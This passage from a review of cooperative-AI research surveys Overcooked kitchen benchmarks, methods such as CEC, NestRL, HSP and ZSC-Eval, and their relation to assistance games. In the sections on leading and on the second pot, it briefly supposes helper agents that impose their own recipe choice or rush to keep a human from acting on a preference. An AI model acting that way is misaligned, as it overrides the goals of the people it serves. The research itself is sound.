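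The method also worked fairly well with people. In a study with 80 participants, CEC agents outscored agents trained with a varied population of partners. They scored lower than agents trained by E3T, a form of self-play that adds randomness to the partner's actions, but those agents had practised in the test kitchens. Participants rated the CEC agents more highly and collided with them less often.

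Other tests have been less favourable to CEC. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports that CEC had a cross-play score of 52 in Counter Circuit, compared with 107 for fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with saved versions of self-play agents. In Coordination Ring, CEC scored slightly higher, 175 to 166.

Agents do much worse when the training kitchens are not based on the test layouts. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto et al., 2025) tests how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar kitchens. Its training algorithms generate kitchens from scratch and are designed to select ones that will help the agent learn. The best combination of algorithm and network averaged 13 points on the five original layouts, less than one soup per game. The same type of network scored 217 when trained directly on those layouts.

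Those scores come from self-play, so the agents failed even without unfamiliar partners. The best agents delivered at least two soups in only 14.6 per cent of games. Part of the difficulty was that about a quarter of the randomly generated training kitchens were impossible to solve. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained CEC agents and tested them in 32 kitchens, most of them rotated, mirrored or narrower versions of simple layouts. The agents averaged 0.46 points. Variety during training is evidently not enough if the new kitchens differ too much from those used in training.

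Variety does not stop conventions from forming either. Zhang and colleagues trained their state-predicting agent with Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which varies both kitchens and partners. They first trained a group of CEC-style agents by self-play, then trained a new agent with them as partners across many kitchens.

The self-play agents trained in many kitchens had not settled on one way of working. In the bottom-left corner of Coordination Ring, some agents carrying an onion preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the agents in each group disagreed about the next action, on a scale where zero means they all behave alike. Across the five original layouts, the average was 0.299 for agents trained in many kitchens and 0.309 for the partner group used in fictitious co-play, whose members had each trained in a single kitchen. The similar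 averages count against the hope that varied kitchens would push self-play agents towards shared habits, although the agents trained in many kitchens did disagree less in Coordination Ring (0.245 compared with 0.384).

A simpler game separates the two difficulties more clearly. It has two goals, and two agents earn a reward only if they both go to the same goal and stay there. CEC agents did well when the researchers moved the goals, as long as the partner was familiar. When the goals had moved and the partner was also new, they earned about half as much as CECP agents.

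CECP also had higher average cross-play scores than CEC in the original kitchens and in 100 generated ones. Varied partners probably explain some of the improvement, but not necessarily all of it, because cross-play scores fell when the researchers removed the next-state prediction. The results suggest that Gessler and colleagues are right about a large part of the problem, but that an agent familiar with many kitchens can still struggle to coordinate with a partner who has different habits.

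### Unfamiliar states and unknown goals

Players in the original kitchens always know what to cook. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that all five layouts allow only one fixed recipe, which makes uncertainty about the partner "purely spatial". State augmentation changes the state an episode starts from, but not the recipe.

The button game is closer to an assistance game in one respect, because the reward depends on something only Alice can see. But the bulb reveals the pet whatever she does, so Bob never has to interpret her choice. If the bulb showed only which button she had pressed, he would have to know what she meant by it. Gessler and colleagues later built six kitchens where players have different information. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems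 that write their policies as code now have the highest cross-play scores in all six.

More practice in unusual states cannot replace information about the goal. A helper in the meal example could see a table with one unit of meat on it thousands of times and still not know whether to add bread or tomatoes.

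## Kitchens with several recipes that both players know

With a single fixed recipe, an agent may be uncertain only about where its partner is going. Many later kitchens have several dishes or a changing list of orders, so the agent should also have to work out what its partner is cooking. Some of their designers describe the task as inferring human intentions, but guessing the partner's dish is still subtask inference when both players know what every dish is worth.

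### Orders on the screen

The current Overcooked-AI software has tomatoes as well as onions, so players can make nine soups, from a single onion to three tomatoes. A layout file can list the soups on order and mark some as bonus orders. *Overcooked: A MARL Task*, a guide to the software, gives an example with two soups that mix onions and tomatoes. Layouts such as Distant Tomato and Many Orders also give players a choice of soups. In HumanCompatibleAI's online demo, the order list appears in a corner of the screen, next to the shared score and the time left.

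In CoGrid's Cramped Mixed Kitchen layout, the orders change during play. There are two order slots. At each timestep, an empty slot has a 0.5 per cent chance of receiving an order for onion soup and the same chance for tomato soup, so it stays empty for about 100 timesteps on average. The players then have 300 timesteps to fill the order. They earn 20 points for delivering a soup that matches an active order and lose 20 for a wrong delivery or an expired order.

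The value of a soup therefore changes over time, but both agents can see the order queue, which shows which soups are on order and how long each order has left. Suppose only onion soup is on order and the partner picks up a tomato. In an assistance game where only the human knew the order, this would be evidence that the human wanted tomato soup. Here the agent can see that a tomato soup would lose points, so the partner either has made a mistake or is preparing for a later order.

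When both soups are on order, the partner may have started either one, so the agent has to infer which. The multi-recipe kitchens used to study coordination are built around this kind of choice.

### Agreeing on a salad

*Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2023) used a kitchen with several recipes to produce varied training partners. Its method, LIPO, trains a population of agents that work well with their own partners but badly with the others. One run produced eight pairs, including some that preferred tomato and carrot salad and others that preferred chopped lettuce. The paper calls this a preference of the "joint policy", which is what a pair has learned to do together.

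*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) adapted this kitchen to study people and agents who adjust to each other. The menu has three salads: lettuce and onion, potato and broccoli, and tomato and carrot. A divider keeps the players apart, and every salad needs one ingredient from each side. The players chop their ingredients and put them on a shared plate, and the player on the right delivers the salad. They have 40 timesteps, and any salad on the menu earns both of them 10 points. Leaving aside small rewards for intermediate steps, their choices determine the result as follows.

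| Agent's choice | Partner: lettuce and onion | Partner: potato and broccoli | Partner: tomato and carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettuce and onion | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Potato and broccoli | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tomato and carrot | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The agent knows this table but doesn't know which column its partner has chosen. In an assistance game, there would be a separate table for each salad the human might want. If the human wanted tomato and carrot, only the bottom-right cell would have a reward, and the pair would get nothing for making a lettuce and onion salad, even if they coordinated perfectly.

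A wrong guess can still waste time in the kitchen with three salads. Suppose the agent has lettuce, potatoes and tomatoes on its side, and the partner has onions, broccoli and carrots. The agent chops a potato and then sees the partner holding a carrot. It can go back for a tomato or wait for the partner to switch to broccoli, but either option uses up some of the 40 timesteps. If both switch at once, their ingredients still don't match. At no point does the agent have reason to doubt that a potato and broccoli salad is worth 10 points.

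Each ingredient belongs to only one salad, so a single carrot identifies the partner's choice. This makes the inference easier than in the sandwich and soup example, where both meals used meat. The harder problem is deciding who should choose first, because if both players wait for a clue, they will deliver nothing. Biswas and colleagues therefore call each recipe a convention.

### What "PO" hides

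Biswas and colleagues sometimes call their kitchen "PO-Overcooked", a name from *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024), where it stands for "Partially Observable Overcooked". This earlier version has nine recipes and a wall between an upper and a lower room. Players can see ingredients and dishes only in the room they are in, but the wall does not hide the recipes or their rewards.

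The 2024 study also used scripted partners that each handled only the ingredients and dishes of one preferred recipe. If an agent prepared the wrong food, its partner stood still, which revealed little about what the partner would accept. The study's method, PACE, gave agents a bonus during training for actions that helped identify the partner. Over five episodes with each unfamiliar partner, PACE agents succeeded 55 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for agents trained with the other methods. Without the bonus, the rate for PACE agents fell to 17 per cent, and they learned not to visit the lower room.

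A completed dish earned both players 10 points whichever recipe they used, so the partner's preference restricted what the partner would do but did not affect the score, even though the task looks like learning what a partner wants. Biswas and colleagues generated partners in the same way and called them "skill-based" rather than "preference-based", which is arguably a better description.

In these kitchens, the agent needs its partner's help to finish anything, so it should respond the same way to a partner who can make only one salad as to a human who wants only that salad. If the agent could make a different salad alone, doing so would still earn full points with the limited partner but would be useless to the human.

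### Training with partners that adapt

NestRL trains agents in stages. It starts with three scripted partners that each make one salad. A group of agents then trains with all three and learns to adjust to whichever salad the partner is making. The final agent trains with ten of these adaptive agents, whose policies are now fixed. Its network has a memory that summarises past actions, including those from earlier episodes with the same partner.

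The formal model adds the partner to the state. If S is the set of kitchen states and M the set of possible partner models, the agent is uncertain about a state in

S × M.

Each model in M describes which recipe a partner tends to follow and how the partner reacts to the agent. The reward, r(s, a), still depends only on the kitchen and the players' actions.

Freezing the earlier agents is meant to prevent the final agent and its partners from developing private signals. The researchers found that agents trained together in the usual way succeeded every time with their own partners but only 19 per cent of the time with unfamiliar ones. Some failed even with agents that had settled on the same salad, so their conventions covered more than the choice of recipe.

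Biswas and colleagues tested the final agent with adaptive partners that were new to it. They also applied the same staged training to five other types of agent and tested GPT-6.1, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, with no training in the kitchen. The table gives success rates, and its last column covers partners who could each make only two of six salads. NestRL had trained with adaptive partners for this test, but the other trained agents had practised only with scripted ones.

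| Agent | Any salad, trained with scripts | Any salad, trained with adaptive partners | Partner limited to two salads |
|---|---|---|---|
| NestRL's network | 63% | 82% | 77% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% | 38% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% | 32% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% | 41% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% | 28% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-6.1 | 89% (no training) | 89% (no training) | 33% |

Training with adaptive partners helped every type of agent, which is good evidence for the method. The evidence for NestRL's particular network is weaker, since three of the others did at least as well after the same training. The large lead in the last column may also come mostly from the difference in training.

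GPT-6.1 succeeded every time with scripted partners, so working out which salad a predictable partner is making is no longer a hard test. When the model couldn't see which salads its partner was able to make, its success rate was lower, rising from 16 per cent in the first episode with a partner to 46 per cent in the fifth.

### Leading instead of asking

The final NestRL agent learned to choose a recipe first because its adaptive partners had learned to wait for someone else to choose. When partners could make any salad, the agent committed to a recipe first in 80 per cent of episodes. In those episodes, the partner's first ingredient belonged to the same salad 84 per cent of the time. Choosing first prevents both players from waiting, although success rates did not differ significantly between episodes where the agent led and those where it followed.

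Leading works because all three salads are worth the same. An assistant that picked up a tomato and led a person to make tomato and carrot salad would fail if that person wanted lettuce and onion. An agent can therefore achieve a high success rate in this kitchen by imposing its choice, which is close to the opposite of what an assistance game should reward.

With limited partners, the agent behaved more cautiously. It picked up an ingredient, held it and watched how the partner reacted. Partners typically responded after 12 timesteps if they could use the ingredient and after 29 if they couldn't. In 61 per cent of the episodes where its first choice was unsuitable, the agent switched to something the partner could use. After switching, it succeeded only 21 per cent of the time, but it never succeeded without switching. In this kitchen, the test reveals what the partner can make, but a helper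 could use the same kind of test to discover a goal.

In a study with 25 people, the team delivered a salad in 79.6 per cent of episodes with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE (t(24) = 2.41, p = .024). Participants also rated NestRL more adaptive, at 4.42 out of 7 compared with 2.56 for PACE. The study used PACE with its original training, so it doesn't show whether NestRL would beat a PACE agent that had also been trained with adaptive partners.

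The instructions told participants that an episode would count only if the salad contained the ingredient they had picked up. This gave their choice some priority over the agent's. But picking up the ingredient also revealed their choice, and the game gave them no reason to care which salad they made. Biswas and colleagues leave hidden goals, including private preferences about the outcome, to future work.

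### When the partner gives orders

Language seems to bring the game closer to assistance, because a person can ask for something specific. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents the Hierarchical Language Agent (HLA), which takes typed or spoken commands in a kitchen with timed orders. A large language model interprets the command, a smaller and faster one chooses a job such as chopping lettuce, and a script carries out the individual moves.

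The commands can be vague, and the agent may need the order list or the earlier conversation to interpret them. If the visible orders are for "Alice Soup" and "David Soup", the agent should interpret "Cook the first soup on the orders" as a request for Alice Soup. If someone who has just asked for chopped onions says "Chop 1 more", the agent has to remember that the earlier request was for onions.

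The agent weighs a command against the score. It chooses the job a with the highest value of

log P(a | s) + α · V(a | s),

where P is the probability that the smaller language model assigns to the job and V is a fixed estimate of how much the job contributes to the score. The weight α is smaller while a command is outstanding and larger once the agent judges it complete. For example, suppose the model gives chopping a probability of 0.8 and serving a soup 0.1, and only serving has any value for the score, with V = 1. At α = 1 the agent chops, but at α = 3 it serves the soup.

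A command therefore gives the agent a temporary human goal, but the posted orders still determine the points. Liu and colleagues tested this with a person who asked for a soup at the start of a game in which that soup was ordered only once. A version of the agent without the large model kept making the soup after the order had gone, which lowered its score. But if the person had wanted more of that soup, continuing to make it could have been the right way to help.

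Another test measured whether agents carried out commands, regardless of the final score. It used ten commands of each of three types, and an agent passed a command if it succeeded within 60 seconds in at least three of five attempts. HLA passed all the commands that specified a quantity, 90 per cent of those that only hinted at a job, and 70 per cent of those with an ambiguous reference. Without the large model, it passed 60, 60 and 30 per cent. This test comes closer to measuring goal inference than the game score does, although the researchers chose the commands and most concern a single job.

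Sixty volunteers then played with HLA and two simpler versions, with 15 people on each map. The table shows the average scores.

| Map | HLA | Without the large model | Without the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 114.4 | 92.5 | 80.9 |
| Partition | 100.3 | 57.7 | 33.0 |
| Bottleneck | 130.3 | 103.8 | 102.4 |
| Quick | 117.2 | 71.2 | 60.8 |

HLA led on every map, and participants preferred it overall. But it was also much faster, taking about 1.1 seconds to choose a job after a command in a separate test, compared with 2.3 and 4.2 seconds for the other two. The scores don't separate the effect of this speed from that of understanding people better.

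### Inferring plans without commands

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, designed DPT-Agent to adapt without waiting for instructions. It works in a burger kitchen where orders expire and beef can burn. A simple rule-based controller keeps the agent moving while a language model reasons in the background and adjusts the rules. The agent is named after dual process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one.

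The slow part includes a "theory of mind" module that writes a description of the partner in ordinary language. It updates the description periodically using

bₙ = LLM(τ, bₙ₋₁),

where τ is the history of the game and bₙ₋₁ is the previous description. The module looks for the person's habits, conventions and plans, such as which part of the burger they tend to prepare. The two players share one reward function, and the history includes the reward at every timestep, which the helper in an assistance game does not see.

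The researchers recruited 71 students and obtained 68 valid sets of results. DPT-Agent averaged 111.5 points on the first map and 160.6 on the second, compared with 103.2 and 152.0 for a version without the theory-of-mind module. Zhang, Wang and colleagues consider this a significant improvement, but a gap of about 8 points is weak evidence with standard errors between 5 and 8. Both versions scored higher than two agents based on existing language-model methods, so the rest of the design probably accounts for much of DPT-Agent's lead over those agents.

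The students' opinions were also mixed. They ranked the full agent first for cooperation on the first map, but on the second they preferred the version that didn't try to infer their plans. The researchers suggest that people may simply like a partner who does more of the work.

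## Partners with private preferences or private recipes

A player who dislikes onions may prefer one soup over another that earns the same points, but this preference doesn't appear in the order list or the score. Several projects since 2023 have given the AI's partner a private goal of this kind, which brings the task closer to an assistance game. The projects differ in what they train the AI player to do about that goal.

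### Partners who don't play for points

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, objected to how fictitious co-play and similar methods build training partners. These methods train the final agent with a pool of self-play agents, which may take different routes and differ in skill but have all learned to maximise the game score. Yu and colleagues cited research in economics and cognitive science showing that people's choices can depart systematically from an objective, even a clearly stated one.

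Their main example is a layout they designed called Distant Tomato. Players can make a soup from three onions or from three tomatoes, and each is worth 20 points. Tomato soup cooks in 10 timesteps instead of 20, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is still the better choice. A soup that mixes the two scores nothing. When the researchers ran fictitious co-play in this kitchen, every agent in the pool settled on onion soup, so the final agent learned to cook only that. With a partner who preferred tomatoes, it kept adding onions and ruined the soup.

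### How Hidden-Utility Self-Play works

Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), fills part of the pool with partners that pursue other rewards. It uses a game with two reward functions. The task reward, R_t, is the ordinary score, and the hidden reward, R_w, is visible only to the partner. The partner's policy π_w maximises R_w, while the AI player has a policy π_a "whose goal is to maximize the task reward". A solution is a pair of policies that satisfies

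J(π_a, π_w | R_w) ≥ J(π_a, π_w′ | R_w) for every alternative π_w′,

J(π_a, π_w | R_t) ≥ J(π_a′, π_w | R_t) for every alternative π_a′,

where J is the expected return under the reward after the bar. Neither player can do better by its own standard by changing only its own policy.

The space of possible hidden rewards is far too large to search, so the researchers limited it to weighted sums of events in the kitchen:

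R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = φ(s, a₁, a₂) · w.

Here φ records which events have just happened, and w holds a weight for each. In Distant Tomato, for example, the weight for taking a tomato from the dispenser could be 0, 10 or 20, and the weight for putting one in a pot could be −10, 0 or 10. A partner with weights of 20 and 10 for these events, and zero for everything else, earns 90 points for filling a pot with three tomatoes from the dispenser, even if nobody serves the soup.

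The 11 weights for this layout allow 34,992 combinations. Yu and colleagues sampled 36 hidden rewards at random and trained a partner for each. Because different rewards often produced much the same behaviour, they kept only 18 of the partners. Their filter starts with one partner and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the total difference in how often the chosen partners trigger each event. Without this filter, the final agent's score in Counter Circuit with a cloned human fell from about 107 to between 80 and 89, even though the pool was larger.

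The other half of the pool came from maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), which trains varied partners on the ordinary score. The researchers took three versions of each of six MEP agents, from different points in training. The final agent then trained on the game reward while playing with partners drawn at random from all 36. Its network had a memory, so it could use a partner's earlier actions to predict the next ones.

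### The 2023 results

The table gives average scores, rounded to whole points, for HSP and three other methods. One of these, TrajDiv, trains partners to follow varied trajectories. Every partner type except the scripts appears with several layouts, because the clones could play only in onion kitchens.

| Partner | Layout | Fictitious co-play | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned human | Asymmetric Advantages | 243 | 248 | 242 | 259 |
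| Cloned human | Coordination Ring | 161 | 163 | 146 | 160 |
| Cloned human | Counter Circuit | 94 | 110 | 57 | 107 |
| Script that places tomatoes | Distant Tomato | 16 | 20 | 23 | 278 |
| Script that places tomatoes and delivers | Distant Tomato | 178 | 180 | 165 | 235 |
| People | Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| People | Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| People | Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

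With cloned human partners, HSP did about as well as the best alternative. Yu and colleagues attributed this to the clones, which covered only a narrow part of the range of behaviour in the human recordings. HSP did far better than the other methods with a script that only put tomatoes in pots. It averaged 277.9 points, or about 14 soups, while the others averaged between 15.6 and 23.3, or about one soup. In sample games on Yu and colleagues' project page, HSP scored 300 with this script and fictitious co-play scored 0.

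Sixty volunteers also took part, 12 in each of five layouts. They first played freely with all four agents and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, then played 24 games aiming for the highest score they could. The researchers made the agents idle for seven steps before each move so that the agents wouldn't do nearly all the work. HSP scored higher than the other agents in Counter Circuit, where it was better at passing onions across the counter, and in Many Orders, where it used the middle pot more.

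In Distant Tomato, HSP had the lowest average score with people, although the scores varied so much that the gap means little. Yu and colleagues report that almost all participants in this layout still considered HSP the best partner. HSP added an average of 1.41 tomatoes per game to pots that already contained tomatoes, which the other agents never did. These results support the researchers' decision to treat people's opinions as more fundamental than the score.

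### The second pot

The tomato script doesn't show that HSP learns what its partner wants and provides it, even though HSP appears to do so there. A kitchen with two pots illustrates why. One pot holds only a tomato that the human has just added, and the other is empty. Both kinds of soup score 20 points, but the human values only tomato soup, at 20 per soup. The helper can fill the pots in three ways that seem sensible.

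| First pot | Second pot | Task reward | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add onions | Onions | 20 | 0 |
| Add tomatoes | Onions | 40 | 20 |
| Add tomatoes | Tomatoes | 40 | 40 |

Adding onions to the first pot is a mistake by either standard, because the mixed soup is worthless. A helper that maximizes the task reward will finish the tomato soup the human has started. It has no reason to prefer tomatoes for the second pot, however, and in a kitchen like Distant Tomato it would do better with onions because onion soup takes less time. If the helper needs 40 timesteps to make and serve an onion soup and 60 for a tomato soup, onion soup earns 0.5 points per timestep and tomato soup earns 0.33.

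In an assistance game, the helper would share the human's reward. Suppose the helper gives probability p to the human wanting only tomato soup, and otherwise expects them to like onion and tomato soup equally. Onion soup then has an expected reward of 0.5(1 − p) per timestep, and tomato soup has a reward of 0.33 whatever the human wants, so the helper should cook tomatoes in the second pot once p exceeds one third.

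A helper that serves the task reward could also infer the human's preference p correctly, but use it to stop the human from acting on that preference. A human who loves tomatoes might drop one into the second pot and ruin the onion soup, so the helper might hurry to fill that pot while the human is busy elsewhere.

HSP trains its final agent for this second kind of behaviour, because R_w affects only how the partner acts. In the earlier notation for an agent's beliefs, the hidden weights belong to φ, the partner's way of playing, and not to θ, which determines what is worth doing. The count of tomatoes added to partly filled pots can't distinguish the two kinds of helper either, because it covers only the first pot, where both behave alike.

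The extra training rewards in Distant Tomato also show the difference. The final agent earned 10 points for fetching a tomato when a pot contained only tomatoes and still had room, provided its partner wasn't already carrying one. It earned another 5 for adding a tomato to a pot if the best order possible for that pot could still be completed afterward, but lost 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. The researchers halved these amounts over the course of training. The agent could recover the penalty by adding the next two tomatoes, so the penalty did not rule out starting a tomato soup. But the penalty did not depend on how much its partner liked tomatoes.

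### What behaviour says about a hidden reward

The final stage of HSP could train the agent on R_w instead of R_t, so that the agent is rewarded for meeting the partner's goal. But the hidden rewards, though useful for producing varied behaviour, probably don't describe what anyone wants. Some give a partner 10 points for making a pot of soup worthless. None has a separate weight for delivering tomato soup, so HSP can represent a fondness for it only indirectly, through events such as picking up tomatoes.

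Yu and colleagues proved a lemma that makes the problem more general. For any policy that depends only on the current state, there is a hidden reward that makes the policy part of a solution to their game. The proof starts with the human's policy π and gives the AI player its best response under the task reward. It then treats the AI player as part of the kitchen and assumes that the human chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q is an action's long-run value and α controls how random the choices are. If a* is the human's most likely action in state s, then

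Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*) = α · ln( π(a | s) / π(a* | s) ).

Suppose a person takes a tomato nine times out of ten and an onion otherwise. With α = 1, the tomato's long-run value to them must be higher than the onion's by ln 9, or about 2.2. But the immediate reward for a*, written b(s), can be any function of the state, and the proof constructs the other rewards to fit. The same behaviour is therefore consistent with many different rewards.

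This freedom would matter to a helper in the kitchen. If the person wants to eat tomato soup, the helper should fetch more tomatoes. If they enjoy putting tomatoes in the pot, the helper should leave that job to them and wash or fetch the plates. They may also be adding tomatoes out of habit, even if they would be happier with onion soup. The lemma also applies to the cloned humans that got stuck walking into each other in the 2019 study. Some reward makes even that behaviour optimal, so finding a reward that fits someone's actions is not enough to show that they are pursuing it.

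The ambiguity doesn't matter for HSP's original purpose. If two hidden rewards lead to the same behaviour, the response that earns the most soup points is also the same. Yu and colleagues even rely on the ambiguity in a further proof, where they choose b(s) so that every policy in a large set has a different reward. The rewards act as labels for ways of playing. But a helper that has to serve the hidden reward must identify the right one, which requires assumptions about what people tend to want or evidence from other situations.

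The lemma covers only people whose behaviour depends solely on the current state of the kitchen, so it excludes someone who acts differently because they remember that the helper ruined the last soup.

### Hidden rewards as a test

In *ZSC-Eval* (2023), Wang, Zhang and colleagues used similar partners to test agents rather than to train them. They were concerned that researchers often produce training and test partners by the same method, which can make a test too easy. Ahmad and colleagues (2026) still did this, testing their agent with a separate population of partners trained in the same way as its training partners.

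In ZSC-Eval, a test partner has the reward

r_w = r + φ · w,

where r is the game score. Including r discourages partners from sabotaging the soup, which some of HSP's hidden rewards encourage. The toolkit also limits the size of the weights and how many events can have one. As in HSP, the other player trains on r alone.

Many of these partners call for the same response, so Wang and colleagues chose a set whose best responses differ as much as possible. They then measured how close an agent π comes to the best response, BR, for each partner:

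J(π, π_w) / J(BR(π_w), π_w).

An agent that scores 80 with a partner gets 0.8 if the best response to that partner scores 100. This is fairer than a plain average of scores, which gives the most weight to partners who are easy to score with. But the agent's score and the best response's score both count game points. In the kitchen with two pots, if we ignore time, a helper that cooks onions in the second pot earns 40 of a possible 40 points and gets 1, though it would get 0.5 if we used the human's own reward.

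Wang and colleagues compared ZSC-Eval's rankings of five methods with rankings from games with people. In Counter Circuit the two rankings were identical, whereas the rank correlation with the human games was 0.60 when cloned humans were the partners and only 0.10 with self-play partners. In Coordination Ring, the correlation was 0.90 for both ZSC-Eval and the cloned humans. Five methods in two kitchens is a small sample, but ZSC-Eval seems to predict fairly well which agents will score highly with people. Adding several recipes to three of the older layouts also made the differences between methods much larger.

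### Two cooks with their own recipes

In *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a human and a robot take turns moving in an Overcooked-AI kitchen, and each has a soup recipe that the other does not know. The recipes are formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for describing what must happen over time. A player's formula is satisfied if the players keep delivering the right kind of soup forever, no matter how many other soups they deliver in between.

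Before play begins, the robot computes which moves by each side are compatible with its own recipe. It then chooses at random among its permitted moves, so that it will try something else if the human blocks its first approach. It also monitors how often the human passes up moves that the robot needs, and asks the human to cooperate if this exceeds a set threshold. It always warns about moves that would make its task impossible.

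A simulated human played until the pair had delivered ten soups or made 500 moves. Gitelson and colleagues repeated each test ten times, with thresholds from 0 to 0.10.

| Recipes | Robot's soup | Human's soup | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Exactly 3 onions | Exactly 3 onions | Both satisfied, with no requests from the robot |
| Compatible | At least 2 onions | At most 2 onions | Human always satisfied; robot satisfied over 70 per cent of the time, and both up to 95 per cent |
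| Incompatible | Exactly 3 onions | Exactly 2 onions | Each satisfied about half the time at a threshold of 0.07 |

The incompatible recipes show most clearly how this differs from assistance. No soup can contain both exactly two and exactly three onions, so the players took turns, a reasonable compromise between two cooks whose recipes matter equally. A helper that aimed only to satisfy the human would have made two-onion soup every time. Lowering the threshold shifts the result further in the robot's favour because the robot seeks cooperation sooner.

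When the recipes are compatible, a two-onion soup satisfies everyone. The robot often arrived at one by trying different moves that suited its own task, without knowing the human's recipe or having to work it out. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can pursue its own goal without getting in the way of someone else's. The human partner was a program, however, and real people might respond differently to a robot that keeps asking them to change their cooking.

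### Separating a chef's wishes from their kindness

A partner's actions can also be misleading because they partly reflect how the partner feels about others. A chef who leaves plates beside a colleague may like handling plates or may want to help the colleague deliver soup. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model this with an intrinsic reward r for each agent and an altruism level λ. For two chefs, the first acts to maximise

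R₁ = r₁ + λ₁ · r₂.

At λ₁ = 0 the chef ignores the other's welfare, at λ₁ = 1 they value it as much as their own, and when λ₁ is negative they are willing to give up some of their own welfare to make the other worse off.

Several explanations generally fit the behavior of a single pair of chefs. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that an observer can recover every λ exactly, and every intrinsic reward up to a constant, by watching each chef in two groups that change the chef's situation in sufficiently different ways. In the plate example, the observer could pair the chef with someone who enjoys cooking but doesn't care about deliveries. If the chef still lays out plates, they probably like doing so. If the chef starts bringing ingredients instead, kindness is the better explanation.

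This partly addresses the problem raised by Yu and colleagues' lemma, which concerns one policy and one partner. A reward that fits a person's behaviour in one situation may fail in another, and each failure rules out some candidate rewards. However, the theorem assumes that the agents play a particular kind of equilibrium and already know one another's intrinsic rewards. Real colleagues may know each other well, but people don't normally know a stranger's goals.

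The researchers tested their method in a small kitchen with three simulated chefs who worked in pairs. One had an intrinsic reward for delivering soup, one for cooking, and one for both. Their altruism levels ranged from −0.25 (slightly spiteful) to 0 (indifferent). The method first estimated the chefs' policies from 1,000 recorded games, then searched for rewards that would make those policies nearly optimal. Using records of all three pairs instead of one cut the error in the intrinsic rewards from 0.225 to 0.016, on a scale where random guessing gives 1.

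Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef in a pair with an AI partner. If it took the first chef's place, it maximised

r̂₁ + λ · r̂₂,

where the hats mark inferred rewards and the researchers could set λ to any level. The remaining chef pursued their true intrinsic reward, and the researchers measured how well that chef did. Unlike the HSP agent, this partner acts on an estimate of the other player's private reward, and the test checks whether the other player benefits.

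When the AI inferred rewards from all three pairs, raising λ helped the human-like chef almost as much as it would have if the AI had known the true rewards. With MAMQL, an older method, raising λ did not help the chef and sometimes made it do worse, because the AI's reward estimates were inaccurate and it worked hard to provide things the chef did not want.

The AI partner is still not a pure helper. It keeps the first chef's preferences as its own, so with λ = 1 it weights them equally with its colleague's. It also learns the rewards from recordings before it starts playing, whereas the helper in an assistance game has to learn the goal while working with its partner.

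### Letting people choose

All these methods use simulated preferences at some point. In *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025), people stated their own preferences. The researchers trained one agent to behave in many ways by giving it extra rewards for delivering dishes, putting onions in pots and plating soup. The weights on these rewards varied randomly between training games, and the agent could see them. Each delivered dish earned both players 1 point, so an agent with a delivery weight of −1 gained nothing by delivering a dish itself and could leave that job to its partner.

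In a first study, 59 people played with an ordinary self-play agent and with this agent, whose weights were all set to zero. They scored higher with the new agent and preferred it in every original layout except Forced Coordination. A second study gave 116 people three versions of the agent. In one version, they could choose "encourage", "neutral" or "discourage" separately for onions and for delivery, which included plating. In another, they could see the settings but not change them, and in the third, the settings were hidden.

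People found the agent they could control more effective and more enjoyable, even after the researchers accounted for the score. On a 21-point scale, control raised the effectiveness rating by 1.55 points and the enjoyment rating by 1.39, compared with the agent whose settings were hidden. This was slightly more than the effect of delivering one more dish, which raised the ratings by 1.25 and 1.23. The agent people could control also rated significantly higher than the agent with visible, fixed settings, but by a smaller margin.

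The participants' choices also give some support to Yu and colleagues' claim that people don't simply maximise the score. They received a bonus for every dish, yet in three of the five layouts they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people wanted a more predictable partner. But some participants may not have known which settings scored best, since they had only three rounds with the controllable agent in each layout before their final choice.

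This agent responds to a person's preference more directly than HSP does, because the settings change the reward it has learned to pursue. But the person has to state the preference before the round begins, and the preference is about who does which job. The agent doesn't need to infer which soup the person wants, because every soup in these kitchens is made of onions.

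## Kitchens where only one player sees the recipe

Hidden-Utility Self-Play gave the partner a private goal, but the AI player was still rewarded with the ordinary score. In OvercookedV2, the score depends on a recipe that only one player can see, so the other has to find it out. Gessler and colleagues built this environment after concluding that the original kitchens mostly tested familiarity with unusual states. They wanted a harder test of coordination between players who had not trained together, and the result is also the Overcooked variant closest in form to an assistance game.

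### A recipe on the wall

Each player in OvercookedV2 sees only the tiles within a set distance, called the view radius. In the experiments, the radius was two, so each player saw a five-by-five window, and the players started in random positions. These changes alone do not make the game much harder. In the five original layouts, agents trained by self-play with a limited view scored about as well as, or better than, earlier agents that could see everything. Most of those kitchens are small and have both players in one room, so an agent soon sees whatever it needs.

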